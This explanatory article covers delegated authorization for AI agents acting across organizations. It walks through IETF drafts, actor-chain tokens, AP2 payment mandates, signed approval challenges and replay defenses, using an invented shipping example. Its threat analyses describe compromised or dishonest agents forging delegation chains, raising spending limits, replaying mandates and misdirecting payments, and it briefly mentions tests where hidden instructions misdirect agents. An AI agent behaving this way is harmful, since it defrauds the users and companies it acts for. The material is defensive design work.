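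In the main example, a company's employees use a wiki and a chat application from different vendors. To read a user's chats, the wiki exchanges evidence of the user's login for an ID-JAG from the company's identity provider. It then exchanges the ID-JAG for an access token at the chat application, without asking the user to approve access there. If Birch's customer portal accepted Alder's logins, Alder's agent could reach Birch in the same way.

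An ID-JAG must identify the issuer, the user, a single receiving authorization server and the client. The receiving server must also check that the client presenting the grant is the one named in it, so someone who stole the grant would also need that client's credentials to use it. The grant can include structured authorization details as well as scopes. Alder and Birch could use these details to express "order 4471, at most $2,000", although either server may modify or omit them.

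However, an ID-JAG wouldn't show that Maya approved this particular shipment. The identity provider issues it according to an administrator's rules, so it shows only that Alder allows this client to act for her at Birch. It may not identify an agent either. A client may include an actor token in its request, but the draft doesn't define how the provider should process the token or whether the grant should contain an "act" claim. More broadly, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) observes that existing specifications have no consistent way to represent delegated actors across grants and access tokens.

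In the draft's examples, the grant lasts five minutes, but the access token that the client gets for it lasts 24 hours. If Birch copied those settings, Alder could revoke Maya's access in the morning and her agent might still be able to book freight that night.

ID-JAG alone doesn't let Birch's agent call Cedar on Maya's behalf. Birch must not reuse Alder's ID-JAG at Cedar, and a new one would have to come from an identity provider that Cedar accepts for sign-on. Birch's agent would also need something to exchange for the new ID-JAG, such as evidence of Maya's login, but that evidence stayed at Alder.

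### The Identity Continuation Assertion returns to the user's identity provider

*Identity Continuation Assertion for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (McGuinness, 2026) tries to supply that missing input. In its example, an expense application calls a travel application, which then has to call a booking application. The user logged in at the start and has since left. The travel application needs a grant that the identity provider could issue, but it has no login credential to show the provider.

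Under the proposal, Alder's identity provider would save a record when it issues the first grant. The record would contain the user, how and when she logged in, which services may receive later grants, the scopes allowed at each service, the maximum number of actors and an expiry time. The provider would return a random identifier for this record. The identifier gives no access by itself, and Alder's agent would pass it to Birch over a secure channel.

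When Birch's agent needs to call Cedar, it obtains an Identity Continuation Assertion, a signed statement that the agent is continuing this particular job. The signer must be a party that Alder's identity provider has approved for the purpose, which could be Birch's own authorization server. The assertion lasts at most five minutes, works once and requires proof that the agent holds its private key. Birch's agent presents it to Alder's identity provider in place of Maya's login. The provider checks the request against its record and, if Cedar and the requested scopes are on the list, issues a new ID-JAG for Cedar.

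Cedar would then have a grant, signed by Alder, that named Maya in a form Cedar could recognize. Birch couldn't add a service or scope that the original record didn't allow. Alder could also end the job by revoking the record. That would stop further grants, but tokens already issued would keep working until they expired or the issuing service revoked them.

This would fix much of the problem, but it doesn't fit Maya's shipment very well. McGuinness assumes that every application in the chain accepts the same company's identity provider, which is reasonable when they all serve that company's employees. But Cedar's customer is Birch, so Cedar has no reason yet to accept logins from Alder. Alder's provider would also have to list Cedar as a permitted service when it creates the record, and Birch may not have picked a broker by then. Even if Alder and Cedar solved both problems, the record would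 limit services and scopes but have no field for a dollar amount.

### Transaction Tokens keep context inside one company

Information can also go missing between agents inside Birch, before the request reaches Cedar. Transaction Tokens are meant to prevent this. DeCock describes them as short-lived signed tokens that record who started a transaction, its purpose and its parameters, for use within one trust domain. If Birch's booking agent put Maya's limit in a Transaction Token, Birch's customs agent would still have the limit when it called Cedar.

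The Transaction Token shouldn't leave Birch, because it can reveal how Birch's internal systems work. The Transaction Token chaining profile therefore lets Birch's agent submit it to Birch's authorization server as the subject token in an exchange. The server reads the full context, removes what Cedar doesn't need, and issues an ordinary authorization grant containing the rest.

This makes the server more likely to have Maya's limit when it writes the grant. Cedar still receives only Birch's version of the transaction, which may omit the limit because someone at Birch has to decide what counts as unnecessary.

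### Status of the standards

The IETF publishes its finished specifications as numbered RFCs. Of the specifications here, only token exchange is known to have a number.

| Specification | Status |
|---|---|
| Token exchange | RFC 8693, a Proposed Standard published in January 2020 |
| Identity and Authorization Chaining | Version 17, dated July 19, 2026; waiting for the RFC Editor on August 21, with no RFC number |
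| ID-JAG | Working group draft; version 04 dated May 21, 2026, with an expiry date of November 22 |
| Identity Continuation Assertion | McGuinness's own draft, dated June 2026, with an expiry date of December 9 |
| Transaction Token chaining profile | Proposal; version 02 in summer 2026 |

The chaining draft is the closest to being published as an RFC, as RFC 8693 already has been. DeCock reports that the IETF's steering group has approved it, and the IETF's status page for the draft (Schwenkschuster and colleagues) lists its intended status as "Proposed Standard". In August, the remaining work was mostly editing.

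The IETF's history page for *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* has an April 2026 list of implementations that includes Keycloak, Ping Identity, Okta and Auth0. Most of the entries are for Cross-App Access, the informal name for the ID-JAG pattern, in which both sides already trust one identity provider. These entries are evidence that companies can buy or download software for a call like Alder's to Birch, but much weaker evidence that they can do so for a call like Birch's to Cedar.

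## Trusting each organization in turn or checking the user's authorization directly

When Birch's server writes the grant for Cedar, Cedar's only evidence of what Maya wanted is Birch's signature. This is hop-by-hop trust, in which each organization relies on what the previous one says. The alternative is end-to-end authorization, in which Cedar checks evidence from Maya or Alder that Birch can't alter.

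### What a dishonest Birch could get past Cedar

In an end-to-end version of the call, Alder's server might sign a grant containing the order number, the $2,000 limit, the restriction on records and the rule about the delivery address. The grant also contains the public key of Birch's agent, so that nobody else can use the grant. Birch's agent attaches the grant to its request and signs a second statement that passes the customs work to Cedar. Cedar checks both signatures and then compares the two sets of limits.

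Now suppose that Birch's owners are dishonest, or that an attacker controls both its agent and its authorization server.

| What Birch tries | Hop-by-hop trust | End-to-end authorization |
|---|---|---|
| Invent an order that Alder never placed | Cedar sees a valid request from Birch | Birch can't produce Alder's signature |
| Drop the rule about the delivery address | Cedar never learns of the rule | Alder's signature no longer matches |
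| Raise the limit from $2,000 to $6,000 | Cedar sees $6,000, signed by Birch | Cedar sees both figures and refuses |
| Spend the same $2,000 at two brokers | Neither broker notices | Neither notices unless they share a record of spending |
| Misdescribe the goods | Cedar can't tell from the request | Cedar can't tell from the request |
| Leave out Alder's grant and charge Birch's own account | Cedar sees normal business | Cedar notices only if it insists on a grant |

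Birch could most easily get around the protection by using its $50,000 account. Reece states the assumption behind all such schemes, that the agent has no other way to take the same action. To satisfy that assumption, Cedar would have to reject any charge for a client order that came without the client's grant. Otherwise, a valid grant from Alder shows what Alder allowed, but not that Birch acted under it.

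End-to-end evidence also can't correct a mistake made at the start, such as Alder's agent misreading Maya's limit as $20,000. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* lists how a system derives the original permissions as one of the things signed delegation depends on.

### Exposure in a chain of five organizations

Hop-by-hop trust gets riskier as chains get longer. Suppose that a request passes through five organizations before it reaches the receiver, that attackers have a 2% chance of taking over each one in a given year, and that any one of them could forge the chain. The chance that all five escape is 0.98^5, or about 90.4%. The chance that attackers take over at least one is therefore

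1 − 0.98^5 ≈ 9.6%.

The 2% is only an illustration, and the risk varies widely among real companies. The calculation also treats the five break-ins as independent. Companies that use the same identity provider might all be broken into together. If they always were, the yearly figure would be 2%, but the attacker would then control the whole chain. The 9.6% is the chance that someone gains the ability to forge a request, not the chance that they successfully forge one.

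With end-to-end evidence, only the first organization can sign the original grant, so the chance that an attacker can forge one goes back to 2%, however long the chain is. Attackers still have a 1 − 0.98^4, or about 7.8%, chance of taking over at least one of the other four organizations. But they can then misuse only what the grant allows, which in Maya's case is $2,000 at a time instead of Birch's $50,000. So end-to-end evidence does more to limit the damage from a break-in than to make break-ins rarer.

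### Ten requirements for delegation across organizations

The August 2026 version of Reece's problem statement lists ten requirements for a solution. Reece submitted it as an individual, without IETF endorsement, and deliberately did not choose a token format or protocol.

| Requirement | What it would mean for Cedar |
|---|---|
| R1. Recursive attenuation | Cedar can check from the grants themselves that nobody passed on more than they held |
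| R2. Cross-organizational verification | Cedar can verify Alder's grant without a prior agreement about this kind of job |
| R3. No runtime callback | Cedar can decide without contacting Alder at that moment |
| R4. Proof of possession | Cedar can confirm that the caller holds the key named in the grant |
| R5. Principal binding | Cedar can tell for whom the agent acts, and that Birch hasn't substituted someone else |
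| R6. Dual-axis authorization | Cedar can check both the agent's authority and the user's own rights |
| R7. Bounded-staleness revocation | Cedar can verify a cancellation offline and knows how old its information is |
| R8. Composable audit | Alder, Birch and Cedar keep tamper-evident records that fit together |
| R9. Format and transport agnosticism | The solution works over protocols that agents already use |
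| R10. Execution-time human authorization | Some actions require a person's approval just before they happen |

According to Reece, no widely deployed mechanism lets a receiver check such a chain locally and also supports cancellation and a combined audit trail. R2 is also limited because, although Cedar can obtain Alder's public key automatically, no protocol can prove by itself that the key belongs to the real manufacturer, which is a problem for registries.

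R6 guards against a mistake that R1 would not prevent. Birch's agent may have permission to fetch shipping records, and Maya may be entitled to see Alder's. If Cedar checked only the agent's permission, someone could trick the agent into fetching another client's records on Maya's behalf. If the agent inherited all of Maya's rights, an attacker who took over the agent would get them too. Reece therefore requires the checks on both the agent's permission and the user's to succeed.

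R10 is the closest match to Maya's rule about the delivery address. The delegated authority must include the rule, which an intermediary may tighten but never remove. A receiver that doesn't recognize the rule must refuse the action. Maya's approval must cover the exact change, including the new address, and work only once. A refused request must not use up the approval. Otherwise, a malicious agent could submit requests that nearly match the approved one and force Maya to approve the change repeatedly.

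Reece includes reports from the developers of EMILIA and OASNT, two systems that meet much of R10. Neither system can yet carry the approval rule through the delegation chain. OASNT keeps the rule in the receiver's own settings, so it would protect Maya only if Cedar already had a similar rule. Reece suspects that existing token formats cause this limitation, since two quite different designs share it. Reece also reports having an implementation that covers all ten requirements, but gives no details.

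### Offline checks and late cancellations

R3 and R7 are hard to satisfy together. If Cedar calls Alder about every request, it learns immediately that Maya has cancelled the order. But each call adds delay, and Cedar can't work while Alder's server is down. Alder also learns when and where its agent's authority is used, which Birch may want to keep private.

If Cedar relies on stored information instead, it may act on a cancelled grant. Suppose Cedar downloads Alder's list of cancelled grants at 9:30 and accepts a list up to an hour old. If Maya cancels her grant at 9:45, Cedar might keep accepting it until 10:30, when it must get a new list or refuse the request. A five-minute maximum would shorten this delay, but Cedar would have to refuse valid requests whenever it couldn't reach Alder for more than a few minutes. Reece doesn't claim to resolve this tradeoff. The problem statement asks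 receivers to set a maximum age, make it stricter for more consequential actions, and refuse requests when their information is too old.

Existing designs make this trade-off in different ways. *AgentCap* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) checks every signature in a chain, and whether any part of the chain has been cancelled, each time an agent calls a tool, without reusing earlier results. This works because one operator's gateway sits between the agents and their tools. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) replaces fixed tokens with a live graph of who has delegated what to whom, which a policy engine consults for each decision. Cancellation can then take effect quickly, but Alder, Birch and Cedar would all have to rely on the same running system.

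*Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026), by contrast, has a reviewer examine a stored bundle of signed messages without any online checks, using public keys that the reviewer obtained through a trusted channel. That suits a dispute months later about what Birch signed, but it wouldn't have helped Cedar discover that Alder had cancelled the order that morning.

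A cancellation can also stop work that should continue. Suppose Alder withdraws its grant while Birch's agent is handling goods for other clients. Cancelling the agent's whole credential would interrupt their shipments too. *VERA* (2026) instead cancels a single link in the delegation graph. An agent stays active if another valid path authorizes it, but must stop once it has lost every path, even if the cancelled link was at another company. The receiver checks this using signed evidence it already holds, but it still has to receive notice of the cancellation.

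### Four partial solutions

Four proposals to the IETF would give Cedar more evidence than Birch's word without fully meeting Reece's requirements.

| Design | What Cedar can verify | Who sees the chain | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor-chain profiles | Which agents took part | All, some or none of the earlier agents are visible, depending on the profile | Authorization servers must support the same profile |
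| Signed actor receipts | Which server added each agent | Everyone who receives the token | Cedar must already trust each signer |
| The delegation_chain claim | Who passed which permissions to whom | Everyone who receives the token | A shared policy language and longer tokens |
| Credentials that travel with the agent | What each company allowed its agent to do | The agent can hide some details | New credentials, trust lists and agreed meanings |

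#### Actor-chain profiles

Prasad and colleagues define six profiles by combining two kinds of evidence with three levels of disclosure. In a "declared" profile, the authorization server asserts that it has preserved the chain. The draft assumes that an agent doesn't collude with its own company's server. That may be reasonable if an attacker controls only Birch's agent, but not if Birch itself is dishonest, because Birch runs both the agent and the server.

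In a "verified" profile, each agent also signs a proof of its own step. The proof covers the user, the agents visible at that point, the next recipient, the time, and a value linking it to the previous step. Birch couldn't produce such a proof on behalf of Alder's agent. But the standard contents don't include scopes or a spending limit, so Cedar could get good evidence that Alder's agent gave Birch a job and still not know how much Birch was allowed to spend. Someone also has to keep the proofs for later audits.

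Either kind of evidence can list all the agents, a selected subset of them, or only the current one. The last option would hide Alder's agent from Cedar, and Cedar must not try to infer hidden agents from other parts of the token. So if Cedar accepted only jobs that began with a known manufacturer, Birch would have to use a profile that reveals the manufacturer.

#### Signed actor receipts

*OAuth Actor Receipts for Delegation Provenance* (McGuinness, 2026) adds a signed receipt for each agent. Alder's server would sign one when it added the purchasing agent to the token's list of agents, and Birch's server would sign another when it added the freight agent. Birch's receipt would include a hash, or digital fingerprint, of Alder's. Cedar would receive both receipts and check that they matched the list.

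Birch can't forge Alder's receipt, but a compromised Birch server could collect genuine receipts from old jobs and put them in a new token. A receipt also doesn't prove what scope or audience applied when it was signed. It would help Cedar establish that Alder's agent was involved, but not that Alder agreed to $6,000.

Another problem arises if the user's name changes along the way. Birch's server turned "maya@alder.example" into "alder-user-17", so the two receipts would name different users. Birch might have inserted a receipt from a job that the same Alder agent did for someone else. McGuinness forbids Cedar to rely on the older receipt for authorization unless Cedar has a trusted way to match the two names.

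Cedar must decide to trust Alder's server before fetching the server's public key. If someone steals a server's signing key, nobody can cancel its receipts one by one, so Cedar has to stop trusting the server and reject everything it signed, including legitimate receipts.

#### The delegation_chain claim

*Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes the permissions themselves in a delegation_chain claim. Each record in the claim identifies the agent that delegated the job, the agent that received it and the time. It can also contain a policy, written as a short program, that sets out what the second agent may do. Alder could put the $2,000 limit in this policy. Cedar would check that each policy was no broader than the one before, and that the last one covered the request.

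An authorization server must sign every record, but the delegating agent's signature is only recommended. If Birch's server signed the record of Alder's delegation and Cedar didn't require a signature from Alder's agent, a dishonest Birch could invent the whole record. If Cedar required both signatures, Birch would also need the private key of Alder's agent to forge the record.

The draft's sample token shows how much a receiver might learn. Besides two delegations, it contains the text the user saw, the time of the click, a session number and a record that the user was on a mobile app. It also shows that signatures can preserve a questionable interpretation of what the user agreed to. The user let an assistant manage a shopping cart, and a note in the token records that the assistant delegated "inventory operations". Every later agent might stay within that permission even though the user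 never mentioned inventory.

Liu and colleagues recommend a default maximum of five delegations, partly to limit the size of tokens. Receivers should also check the current status of every agent credential in the chain, and one cancelled credential makes the whole chain invalid. If Cedar has to ask each issuer for that status, the check brings back the calls Reece wants to avoid.

#### Credentials that travel with the agent

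Diaconu, Yannuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Domain AuthZ Information sharing for Agents*, start from the metadata file that identifies an agent by its web address. They add a verifiable credential with facts such as the agent's permissions, the company that issued the credential, and whether the agent may delegate. When one agent delegates to another, the second agent's permissions are the intersection of four sets:

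effective scope = what the first agent may delegate ∩ what the second agent may do ∩ what the first agent granted ∩ what the receiver allows

Suppose Alder's agent may delegate up to $5,000 in spending and grants Birch's agent $2,000 for this order. Birch's agent has its own limit of $50,000, and Cedar allows at most $10,000 for a job of this kind. Birch's agent can spend up to $2,000, the smallest of the four amounts. Its own higher limit doesn't raise that amount, and Cedar can still impose a lower one.

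Each delegation also produces a record of both agents, their companies, the scope, the time and the expiry date, with a hash that links it to earlier records. Agents can use selective disclosure, which lets the holder of a credential reveal only some of its contents. However, the sample puts the credential in the agent's metadata file, and the draft criticizes ordinary metadata files for being public. Alder would presumably want to keep the details of order 4471 somewhere else.

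This draft requires Cedar to put Alder on an explicit list before accepting its credentials. A valid signature alone isn't enough, because a dishonest company might control its own login service, authorization server and metadata, and make all three give the same false information. The list would protect Cedar from unknown companies, but Cedar also couldn't accept a job from a new manufacturer until someone had reviewed the company.

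### Research prototypes

Several research groups have built tokens that carry limits from one agent to the next. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) describes a token made of signed blocks. Alder would sign the first block, which sets the permitted actions, a budget, a maximum number of delegations and an expiry time. Alder's agent would add a block for Birch's agent, and Birch's agent would add a narrower one for Cedar's. Each new block has to give a reason for the delegation. Cedar's software would read all the blocks and reject the token if any block exceeded a limit set in an earlier one.

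In Prakash's benchmarks, each delegation added 340 to 380 bytes. A token with five delegations took less than 2.5 kilobytes, and the software verified it in under a millisecond. Prakash also ran a live job ten times, with one agent using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash passing work to another. Creating, extending and checking the token took 2.35 milliseconds out of an average of 2,749, or 0.086%. These results suggest that the cryptography itself adds little enough time and data to be practical, but the tests ran on a single computer, so they don't show how long companies would need to find and approve each other's keys.

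The prototype also rejected all 600 attempted attacks, 100 in each of six categories. An ordinary signed token stopped four of the categories but missed excessive delegation and a blank reason for delegating, because ordinary tokens have no rules about either. The budget only sets a ceiling for one token and doesn't keep a running balance, so Cedar's own software would have to add up the charges. Prakash also relies mainly on tokens that last less than an hour instead of a system for cancelling them.

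Suresh and Gao use a simpler rule for passing permissions on. If the first agent has action a, resource r, budget b, expiry time e and d remaining delegations, the second agent's values must satisfy

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d.

The software can check this without deciding whether one action is narrower than another, but an agent with access to all of Alder's shipping records couldn't delegate access to just one. When AgentCap was tested with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, no attack succeeded in two standard tests that use hidden instructions to misdirect an agent. Those tests don't involve a dishonest company in the middle of a chain.

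Small design choices can undo the protection. *NostrAgent* (2026) requires each agent's list of resources to be a subset of the previous agent's, but treats an empty list as unrestricted. Each check covers only one step, so an empty list can remove the restrictions set earlier in the chain. For example, Alder might limit Birch to the record for order 4471, but if Birch's first agent passes an empty list to its second, the second could request any record. Comparing every grant with all the earlier ones would catch this.

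Even a careful comparison of permissions requires shared definitions. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) lets a service verify that each grant only narrows the previous one, but notes that the meaning of "narrower" depends on the domain. Cedar can easily compare $600 with $2,000, but it can't determine whether "clear on usual terms" is narrower than "arrange import" unless the companies have defined both. *InterSAGE* (2026) reduces the comparison to set intersection and signature checks, which software can do easily, but someone still has to decide what belongs in the sets.

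### The case for each approach

The strongest practical argument for hop-by-hop trust is that companies can already use it, whereas the four designs above are still individual proposals. Kühlewind (2026) requested an IETF session on tracing delegation between agents in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*. The IETF's page lists the request as declined on July 6, but the identity consultant Heather Flanagan reports that an AUDIT session took place at the IETF's later meeting in San Francisco. The session is a sign of interest, but a standard is still some way off.

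Hop-by-hop trust also gives Cedar a clear counterparty. Cedar knows Birch, has an account for it and can bill it. If Birch's agent orders something that Alder never wanted, Cedar can show Birch's signature and leave Alder and Birch to settle the dispute. For a $40 filing fee, this is probably better than checking a manufacturer that Cedar has never dealt with.

Trusting each organization in turn can also reveal much less about the user. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, warns that agents' requests may show a person's goals and constraints, and which decisions they were willing to delegate. Her example is a traveler who needs a flight that accommodates a medical condition, fits a budget and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. No single company needs to know all of that. If the same identifier appears in many chains,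 different services could also link a person's activities, and Diaconu and colleagues point out that the agent's home company can't stop them.

Companies also have secrets to protect. Birch may not want Cedar to have its client list, since Cedar could approach those clients directly. Alder may not want Cedar to know that it would pay up to $2,000.

The case for end-to-end evidence is strongest when Birch can't repair the harm. Birch can refund an excessive charge, but if its agent gives Cedar all of Alder's shipping records, Birch can't make them secret again. After their experiment with the hospital's agent, Donno and colleagues concluded that agents need a way to verify delegation back to its origin. Such evidence can also protect an honest Birch by showing that Alder set the $2,000 limit and Birch passed it on unchanged.

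Better design can prevent some of the loss of privacy. Flanagan notes that an agent can often prove its authority without identifying the person who granted it. Alder could sign a grant for order 4471 that replaces Maya's name with a random one used only once, and keep the link between the two in its own records. Cedar could still check that Birch hadn't switched the user, as R5 requires.

The spending limit is harder to hide. If Birch gives Cedar's agent $600 of Maya's $2,000, Cedar has to see Alder's figure to check that Birch had $600 to give. Birch could conceal the figure with selective disclosure, but Cedar would then have to take Birch's word, unless the companies used more elaborate cryptography. Birch could avoid the problem by asking Alder for a separate $600 grant for customs work, but this adds another request.

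Cedar can use different approaches for different jobs. It could keep Birch as its paying customer, accept Birch's word for routine filings, and require a grant signed by the client for large charges or access to records. Diaconu and colleagues also recommend stricter checks for more sensitive work. They consider ordinary metadata files sufficient for nonsensitive work inside one company, and reserve verifiable credentials for business-sensitive work between companies. For regulated data and irreversible actions, they would also require fresh authorization each time a request passes between companies.

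## Signed user approvals for particular transactions

A signed grant from Alder could show Cedar that Birch's agent may spend up to $2,000 on order 4471, but not that Maya had seen a particular charge and agreed to it. For that, Cedar would need a description of the action with her approval attached. Payment companies have done the most work on this, because someone has to absorb the loss when a customer disputes a charge.

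### What the user signs in the Agent Payments Protocol

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. It uses mandates, which are signed records of what a user authorized. In the original design, as South describes it, an Intent Mandate held the user's instructions and a Cart Mandate held a specific purchase. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, instead divides mandates into a Checkout Mandate, which covers what the user is buying and goes to the merchant, and a Payment Mandate, which covers the payment and goes to the companies that handle the money.

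AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out who signs and checks each mandate. Suppose that Birch sells freight through AP2 and that Maya is at her desk when the price arrives:

1. Birch sends Alder's agent a signed checkout, which lists the service and a price of $1,850.
2. The agent drafts both mandates and puts a hash of the signed checkout in each.
3. A "trusted surface" shows the mandates to Maya and gets her approval. This is a screen that ordinary software controls, because AP2 doesn't allow a language model to run it.
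4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to a credential provider, such as a digital wallet, which checks it and releases a payment credential.
5. The agent gives Birch the credential and the Checkout Mandate. Birch compares the hash with the checkout it signed, and its payment processor checks that the credential is for that checkout.
6. Birch and the processor return signed receipts.

If Birch raised the price to $1,950 after Maya approved, the new checkout would have a different hash and her approval wouldn't match it. Alder's agent couldn't alter the purchase either. AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker, so ordinary software at each company has to check the approval.

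However, a company may accept mandates signed by an agent provider, the business that supplies the agent, instead of the user, if that provider is on its trusted list. Birch would then rely on the provider's word that Maya approved, which is hop-by-hop trust again.

### Approval in advance

If Maya doesn't want to wait for a quote, she can use AP2's autonomous mode and approve "open" mandates that contain constraints, such as a $2,000 maximum and Birch as the only payee. These mandates also contain her agent's public key and should expire as soon as the task allows. When Birch sends its checkout, the agent signs "closed" mandates for that purchase and presents them with the open ones. Birch and the credential provider check that her agent signed the closed mandates and that the purchase meets the constraints.

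Approval given in advance is weaker evidence than approval at the time of purchase. It shows that Maya accepted a range of possible purchases and that her agent chose one of them. If the agent paid $1,990 for a slow service when a better one cost $1,500, every check would pass.

Software must also be able to evaluate the constraints. AP2 lets developers add new kinds of constraint, but each needs a defined format and a checking procedure. In an example from AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a user wants two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. The seller can check the price, but it can't check "close" unless someone has translated that into rows or sections. A merchant that is unsure whether it can meet a request can require the user to come back and confirm.

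AP2 wouldn't carry Maya's approval as far as Cedar, because Birch is the merchant in her purchase and then buys customs work from Cedar in a separate transaction. AP2 could in principle let one shopping agent pass mandates to another, but the current specification leaves this out.

### What other payment systems prove

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol authenticates agents to merchants, according to *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026). The protocol could help Birch tell Alder's agent from an impostor, but it doesn't show that Maya agreed to pay $1,850.

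The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and Stripe, uses payment tokens that restrict the amount, currency, merchant, checkout session and expiry time (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, 2026). Such a token limits what Birch can charge. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent produces proof of what a user authorized, but only after the fact. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) therefore classes it as a tool for resolving disputes, not preventing them.

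Google has donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, which isn't developing a rival protocol. According to AP2's documentation, two FIDO working groups will handle further standardization, one on agent authentication and one on payments. A FIDO standard based on AP2 would presumably prove much the same things as the mandates do now.

### Asking Maya about a new address

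Maya also wanted her agent to ask before changing the delivery address, which isn't a payment. *OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge* (Rosomakho, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more general method, in which the service that receives a request signs a description of the action and a person approves that description.

Suppose Birch's agent asks Cedar to change the address on order 4471. Cedar's service holds the request and returns a signed challenge. The main claims might look like this, with invented details:

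```json
{
  "iss": "https://api.cedar.example",
  "aud": "https://auth.alder.example",
  "txn": "address-change-83",
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "delivery_address_change",
    "order": "4471",
    "new_address": "12 Dock Road, Rotterdam"
  }],
  "reason": "Address changes need the shipper's approval."
}
```

Birch's agent passes the challenge to Alder's agent, which passes it to the software that Maya uses for approvals. That software checks Cedar's signature and sends the challenge to Alder's authorization server. The server checks the signature again, decides who must approve, and shows Maya the new address. If she agrees, the server issues an access token with the same transaction identifier and a description of the approved change. The server may narrow Cedar's request but not broaden it. The agents pass the token back to Cedar, which compares it with the original challenge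 before changing the address.

Neither agent may reword the challenge, and Cedar's signature would expose any attempt. This would fix a weakness in A2A's TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED, where each agent writes its own explanation of what it needs. An A2A message could carry the challenge in a separate field so that software doesn't confuse it with ordinary text. A signed challenge, like the verifiable credentials DSR Corporation proposes for A2A, would be better than the common arrangement DeCock describes, in which an agent asks its user a question locally and the receiving service can't verify the answer.

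The "aud" claim names the authorization server, which decides who is asked for approval. Cedar must choose a server that it trusts to approve the change and that recognizes Cedar. The easiest choice would be Birch's server, since Birch is Cedar's customer. That server could then decide, under its own policy, that a Birch employee should approve. Cedar would receive a valid token even though Maya never saw the address. Cedar also needs another way to learn that the change requires approval, because the proposal doesn't carry Maya's rule to Cedar.

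In the draft's examples, the challenge expires after five minutes and the token after two. Those times would suit someone at a computer, but a company could set longer ones for an approver who might be in a meeting. The draft recommends single-use tokens for high-impact actions but leaves the decision to the receiver, whereas Reece would require them. This early draft, dated June 2026, expires on December 27 unless a newer version replaces it.

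### Replays and reuse in the wrong context

A signature remains valid when a thief resends it or an agent retries a payment after a timeout. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, tested two defenses at eBay. The first puts a one-time number in each mandate and rejects any number that has already been used. The second puts a hash of the task, agent, merchant and permitted action in the mandate, then compares it with the request that arrives.

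The researchers simulated many agents making payments at once and tried each defense separately and together. Their baseline checked only signatures and expiry times.

| Checks | Same payment sent again | Mandate used for another task or merchant |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and expiry only | Missed | Missed |
| With a one-time number | Stopped | Missed |
| With a context hash | Missed | Stopped |
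| With both | Stopped | Stopped |

The perfect scores are unsurprising, since these are fixed rules and the attacks were the ones they were designed to stop. The finding that a company needs both is more useful. The overhead was small. Verification took about 3.8 milliseconds at 10,000 transactions per second, mostly to check signatures, and the list of used numbers took up about 12 megabytes. But the list has to be consistent across brokers, because two brokers with separate lists might each accept the same mandate once, unless the context hash named the broker.

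The tests predate version 0.2 of AP2, which added protections against replay. One new rule forbids an agent from presenting another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one. This rule works only if the agent follows it, so receivers still need their own records. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) rate replay in version 0.2 as a medium-severity threat, at 6.3 out of 10 for a single agent and 6.7 when several agents can reuse a mandate at the same time.

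Jiang and colleagues looked for such problems in four payment protocols, including AP2. They modeled the protocols in Tamarin, a program that either proves that a security rule holds or finds a sequence of events that breaks it. The simulated attacker could intercept, repeat and reorder messages. Among other rules, they tested whether one credential could pay for more than one thing and whether simultaneous charges could exceed the budget.

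The researchers ran 86 cases: 46 reproduced known problems or calibrated the models, and 40 revealed new problems. For each violation, they changed the one condition responsible and confirmed that the rule then held and normal payments still worked. In one case, the x402 protocol let a server deliver a product before the payment was final, so the buyer could keep it even if the payment was later reversed. Most of these results concern specifications, and a careful company may already have added the missing checks.

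### Several agents spending one budget

Blackburn and colleagues, executives at the identity company ChainIT, give the example of an agent with $5,000 left to spend this month. Two requests for $4,000 payments arrive together. If the software checks both against the balance before subtracting either, it approves $8,000. Their protocol, Provable Authority, reserves the money before it authorizes a payment, so the second request fails.

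Provable Authority also computes a hash of the payment's details, including the payee, destination account, amount and fees. Everyone who must approve the payment approves that hash. Just before the money moves, the software that submits the payment recomputes the hash from the actual instruction and uses up a single-use credential. If someone changes the bank account after approval, the hashes no longer match.

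The paper cites Lan and colleagues and adds a check on the approver. Maya's signature on a mandate shows that she agreed to a purchase, but not that Alder allows her to spend the money. Provable Authority would check this against a record of who at Alder may approve what. This would help Birch, which can't see Alder's internal rules. However, Birch would have to trust ChainIT's keys and records, and the paper reports no tests of the design.

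Reserving money becomes harder when a connection fails. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) describes a case in which one agent reserves money and sends a payment request. The money goes back into the budget, a second agent spends it, and then the first payment goes through. The paper also cites earlier research that documented 63 budget overruns in production systems.

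*TrustBound* (2026) avoids this by never automatically releasing money that an agent has claimed. If an agent claims $300 of a $500 travel budget and its task is then withdrawn, the $300 remains unavailable because the agent may already have spent it. Under this rule, if Birch's agent reserved $600 for Cedar and lost the connection, Maya could spend only $1,400 until someone found out what had happened.

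An agent can combine valid approvals into the wrong set of payments even when the balance is correct. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four payments of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. The payer approves an original recipient and one alternative for each payment, but allows at most one of the four to switch to its alternative. The payer then switches the recipient of the 12-unit payment, but the payments fall due before the payment service can verify which switch the payer chose.

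One safeguard is to cap the total that can go to alternative recipients. The cap must be at least 12 units, since the payer might switch the largest payment. A compromised agent could then pay 12 to the old recipient and send all three payments of 4 to alternatives, so all 24 units would go to the wrong people. If the service instead allows only one switch, the agent can misdirect at most 16 units, by paying 12 to the old recipient and 4 to an alternative.

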